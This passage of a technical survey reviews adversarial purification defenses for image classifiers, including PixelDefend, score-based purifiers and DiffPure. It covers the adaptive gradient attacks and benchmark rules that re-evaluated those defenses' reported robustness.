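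Theagarajan and Bhanu also report that generating 50 attacks against ShieldNets took 27 hours on two GPUs, compared with the 10 hours Song and colleagues needed for 100 images. But the attack by Song and colleagues left those 100 images unchanged, so the 10-hour figure is the running time of an attack that never worked.

### Later attacks and autoregressive purifiers

Literature searches found no independent attack on either defense. This is weak evidence in their favor, because few researchers may have tried. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) from three machine learning conferences, while these two appeared at computer vision conferences.

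The searches also found no confirmed purifier from 2025 or 2026 built on an autoregressive image model. New papers such as *AMRM-Pure* (2026) still cite PixelDefend, but *NAPPure* (2025) describes diffusion models as the mainstream choice for estimating how probable an image is.

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, use a newer kind of autoregressive image model as a classifier. The model converts an image into 680 tokens, which are entries from a learned codebook, and predicts them in order from coarse to fine detail. This order replaces raster order for much the same reason that Bai and colleagues gave, which is that raster order loses the structure of the image. To label an image, the system computes the image's probability under each class and picks the class with the highest.

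Such a model could in principle purify images too, in far fewer steps than PixelDefend's 3,072. But Chen and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to an image's internal features changed 69% of its tokens and noticeably altered its likelihood, even though the picture looked almost the same. They had to average over several noisy copies to get stable predictions. An attacker could probably do more than random noise does, and converting the image to tokens would add another step without a usable gradient. A purifier of this kind would therefore need the same adaptive tests that PixelDefend failed.

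## Purification with diffusion models

Song and colleagues searched for more probable images one value at a time because they could not get the gradient of the PixelCNN's likelihood to lead to one. Later purifiers use networks that learn this gradient directly. The gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image x is called the score, and it points toward more probable images. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, used a network s that learns the score by removing noise. Training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image x, which gives a noisy image x̃, and then minimizes

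$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x}) - x\big\|^2$$

The term σ²s(x̃) is therefore the network's estimate of the correction that would restore the clean image. Yoon and colleagues prefer learning s to learning a density, because a model can estimate probabilities well and still get their gradients wrong.

The first version of the system moved each image along the score without randomness. It withstood most attacks but was vulnerable to one that estimated the gradient of the whole purification. The revised version therefore adds random noise before purifying, with a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, to mask an adversarial change of at most 8. It purifies ten noisy copies of each image and averages the classifier's outputs. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes up to that size was about 70%.

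### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues extended this approach to diffusion models in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Their defense, DiffPure, goes only part of the way from the image to pure noise and then reverses the process:

1. Shrink the attacked image x_a slightly and add Gaussian noise z:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; z$$

2. Remove the noise in small steps of length h. Each step follows the score network s and adds a little fresh noise z′, where β(t) sets the noise level at time t:

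$$x(t-h) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x(t) + 2\,s(x(t), t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\; z'$$

3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The stopping time t* involves the same trade-off as PixelDefend's purification radius. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0 to 255 scale.

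They prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as noise is added, but the theorem does not say how close they are at t*. Suppose an attacker changes every color value by 8. After the shrinking, each value differs by 7.6, which is small compared with noise of 41. But the change forms a pattern across 3,072 values, and along that pattern the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image are

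$$\frac{7.6}{41} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 10$$

standard deviations apart. Noise that hides the change in any single pixel therefore leaves the pattern as a whole easy to detect, and the score network may respond to it.

With a wide ResNet, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 89% on clean images and 70.64% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, made up of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a search for the smallest successful change, and a random search that needs no gradients. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training images, scored 65.24% under AutoAttack.

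### Three differences from PixelDefend

| | PixelDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | None | Noise at the start and in every step |
| Loop on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 steps, one color value each | About 100 steps, all values in each |
| Exact gradients | Blocked by the argmax | Available, but expensive |

DiffPure's measured accuracy depends heavily on randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 71% to 40%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly. The random version may be harder to fool, or its gradients may just be noisier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separates the effect of randomness from the removal of the adversarial change by letting the attacker know the random draws. It concludes that diffusion purifiers are robust mainly because randomness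 helps them avoid the most effective attack directions, and that they do little to remove the adversarial change.

A long loop of reverse steps seems to add very little protection. Using a sampler that can take longer steps, *ADBM* (2024) reports 41% robust accuracy under an attack with full gradients, whether the sampler takes 100 steps or one. A long loop makes the attack require more computation, as it did for PixelDefend.

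Each step of DiffPure is a smooth function of the image, so the chain rule gives an exact gradient, but computing it can take a lot of memory. Ordinary software stores the network's internal results for every step until it has computed the gradient, so 100 steps need about 100 times the memory of one. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. It reconstructs the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. But any errors the numerical solver makes in the reconstruction also make the gradient wrong.

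A simpler method is checkpointing, which saves the image after each step and recalculates the network's internal results while computing the gradient. It takes more time but introduces no approximation. Neither method would have fixed Song and colleagues' attack if the argmax caused its zero gradients.

### Why the identity gradient is a weak attack here

Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure with BPDA, using the identity as the purifier's gradient and averaging over random draws. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy and their comparison lists PixelDefend at 9%, but this gap is due more to the attack than to the two defenses.

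A simple model shows how far a diffusion purifier is from the identity. Take one pattern of pixel changes, and suppose that its strength varies across photographs with standard deviation v. If everything is Gaussian and the noise has standard deviation σ relative to the image, then raising the pattern's strength in the input by one unit raises its average strength in the purified image by

$$\frac{v^2}{v^2 + \sigma^2}$$

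For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, σ is about 43. A broad pattern of light and dark with v = 200 has a slope of 0.96, so it passes through almost unchanged. A fine texture with v = 5 has a slope of 0.01, because the purifier replaces it with texture it generates. The identity has a slope of 1 for both.

An ordinary classifier's gradient usually contains a lot of fine texture. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so this texture can determine most of the attack's steps, which the purifier then erases. Averaging over more random draws makes the gradient estimate less noisy but does not correct this error.

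Attacking a diffusion purifier through a network trained to imitate it may work no better. Räber and colleagues tried this and suspected that their network failed to capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run. They had more success against a weaker purifier with only nine steps, where they could compute the full gradient. That attack started from just 64 images and took two days on two A100 graphics cards.

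### The first re-evaluations

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defenses that alter the input or the model during classification, a category in which they include PixelDefend. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four weakened an already robust classifier. The defenses also made classification between 2 and 518 times slower.

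One of the nine was the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues, who had used the identity gradient even though the purifier consists entirely of differentiable networks. Croce and colleagues computed the gradient directly, averaged it over 200 random draws at each step, and reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%.

They also found an error that resembles Song and colleagues' failed attack. When AutoAttack cannot fool a classifier, it returns the original image by default. Some researchers had run it on an undefended classifier and passed the results to the defended system, so many of their "adversarial" images were clean photographs. One defense's accuracy was 60.9% on these images but 52.2% when the attack returned its best attempts instead.

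Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, did the same kind of test for DiffPure. When the full gradient needed too much memory, they computed it through a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. They then tested the resulting images on the real defense. Their PGD attack took 200 steps, averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, and used 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8. GDMP, from *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), purifies an image several times and guides the reverse process toward the input. Accuracies are in percent:

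| Purifier | Identity gradient | Gradient through the purifier or surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 67 | 33 |
| DiffPure | 81 | 47 |
| GDMP | 76 | 24 |

With the adjoint method, DiffPure had kept 74% accuracy under the same type of attack, so the adjoint gradients were only slightly more useful to the attacker than the identity. AutoAttack left DiffPure at 64%, 17 points higher than PGD did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaging, with gradients computed through the full defense if memory allows and through a surrogate otherwise.

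### DiffBreak

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) argues that even attacks with supposedly exact gradients were faulty. Some averaged over too few random draws. In others, rounding could make the gradient computation evaluate the network at slightly different diffusion times than the purifier had. Attacks on guided purifiers also omitted the gradient of the guidance.

The last error greatly affected the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. Its reported accuracy was about 92%. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. Without them, the attack misses the only route by which the input affects the output. When the missing gradient was restored, about 97% of the images received a wrong label after at least one of 128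 purifications. A similar omission may explain Song and colleagues' zero gradients.

That result also depends on how one scores a random defense. Most earlier evaluations purified the finished adversarial image once. If an image fools the classifier in 10% of purifications, a single test will count it as correctly labeled 90% of the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Kassis and colleagues therefore report two stricter figures. One counts an image as correct only if all ten purifications give the right label, and the other takes a majority vote of the ten. The following percentages are for 256 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8:

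| Purifier | Gradient | All ten correct | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Identity | 33 | 72 |
| DiffPure | Corrected | 17 | 39 |
| GDMP | Identity | 28 | 54 |
| GDMP | Corrected | 7 | 17 |

With a single purification, DiffPure's accuracy was 48% under the corrected attack, compared with 62% in a recent evaluation by another group. But Lee and Kim had already reduced it to 47% with approximate gradients, so the correction may add little on this measure. It matters more when all ten purifications must be classified correctly. By that standard, accuracy was 37% under an earlier full-gradient attack and 17% under the corrected one.

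Kassis and colleagues also dispute defenders' assumption about why purification should work, which is that the diffusion model returns any input to the distribution of natural images, so an attacker can only look for weaknesses in the classifier. The score network is a neural network too, and its output depends on the attacked image. Kassis and colleagues prove that following the gradient through the purifier optimizes the whole sequence of denoising steps, pushing the distribution of purified images toward ones that the classifier mislabels. The theorem does not establish how well the attack succeeds, so the case against DiffPure still depends on the measured accuracies.

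Another attack, which spreads smooth changes over many neighboring pixels, left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This agrees with the simple model above, in which broad patterns pass through the purifier almost unchanged. The attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the largest change to any pixel, so the 3% is not comparable with results at a budget of 8.

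### Replies and recent results

DiffPure has held up much better than PixelDefend. It places an ordinary classifier behind a random purifier and still classifies nearly half the images correctly under the best single-purification attacks, and 39% by majority vote. These figures are upper bounds, though, and successive attacks have lowered them.

Another reply is to train the diffusion model with adversarial perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* does this and reports better robustness across several datasets and attacks. Such training gives up part of purification's original appeal, which was that it didn't require training against a particular attack.

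Some defenders now test their own purifiers more strictly. *AMRM-Pure* uses exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 random draws per step. *TARO* (2026), whose purifier runs an optimization for each image, includes in its attack the second derivatives that attacks on MimicDiffusion had missed. *NADD* (2026) uses Lee and Kim's surrogate because the adjoint method can overstate accuracy. *PurSAMERE*, by contrast, reports an average accuracy of 66% under BPDA attacks. Given the results for DiffPure, that figure needs to be checked with gradients computed through the purifier.

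Exact gradients remain difficult to obtain for diffusion-based purifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute them with less memory, but still lists memory and random variation as the main obstacles to testing these purifiers.

An attacker may not need the target's gradients. Wang and colleagues computed attacks through a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested the images on eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier. At a budget of only 4 on ImageNet photographs, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on average. Keeping the purifier secret, or making it too slow to differentiate through, would offer little protection against such attacks.

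### Benchmark rules and the current standard

Such defenses are hard to test, which has shaped the entry rules of *RobustBench*, the main public ranking of robust classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues require that a classifier generally have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time for the same image, and run no optimization loop when it labels an image. Defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and no standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

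PixelDefend would fail the conditions on gradients and loops. DiffPure fails the condition on randomness, and its long reverse process creates the same practical problem as an optimization loop. The rules could exclude a defense that works, and the benchmark's developers say they will relax the rules if reliable tests become available.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of classifiers that meet the rules. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a BPDA attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

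The top entry on the leaderboard is an adversarially trained wide ResNet with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack at a budget of 8. Mądry and colleagues' original network scores 44.04%. DiffPure's original 70.64% would be close to the current record, but Lee and Kim measured 47%, which is close to the score of Mądry and colleagues' network. Diffusion models have contributed more to the leaderboard as a source of training images than as purifiers. An adversarially trained network that used 50 million synthetic images from such models scores 70.69% without a purifier.
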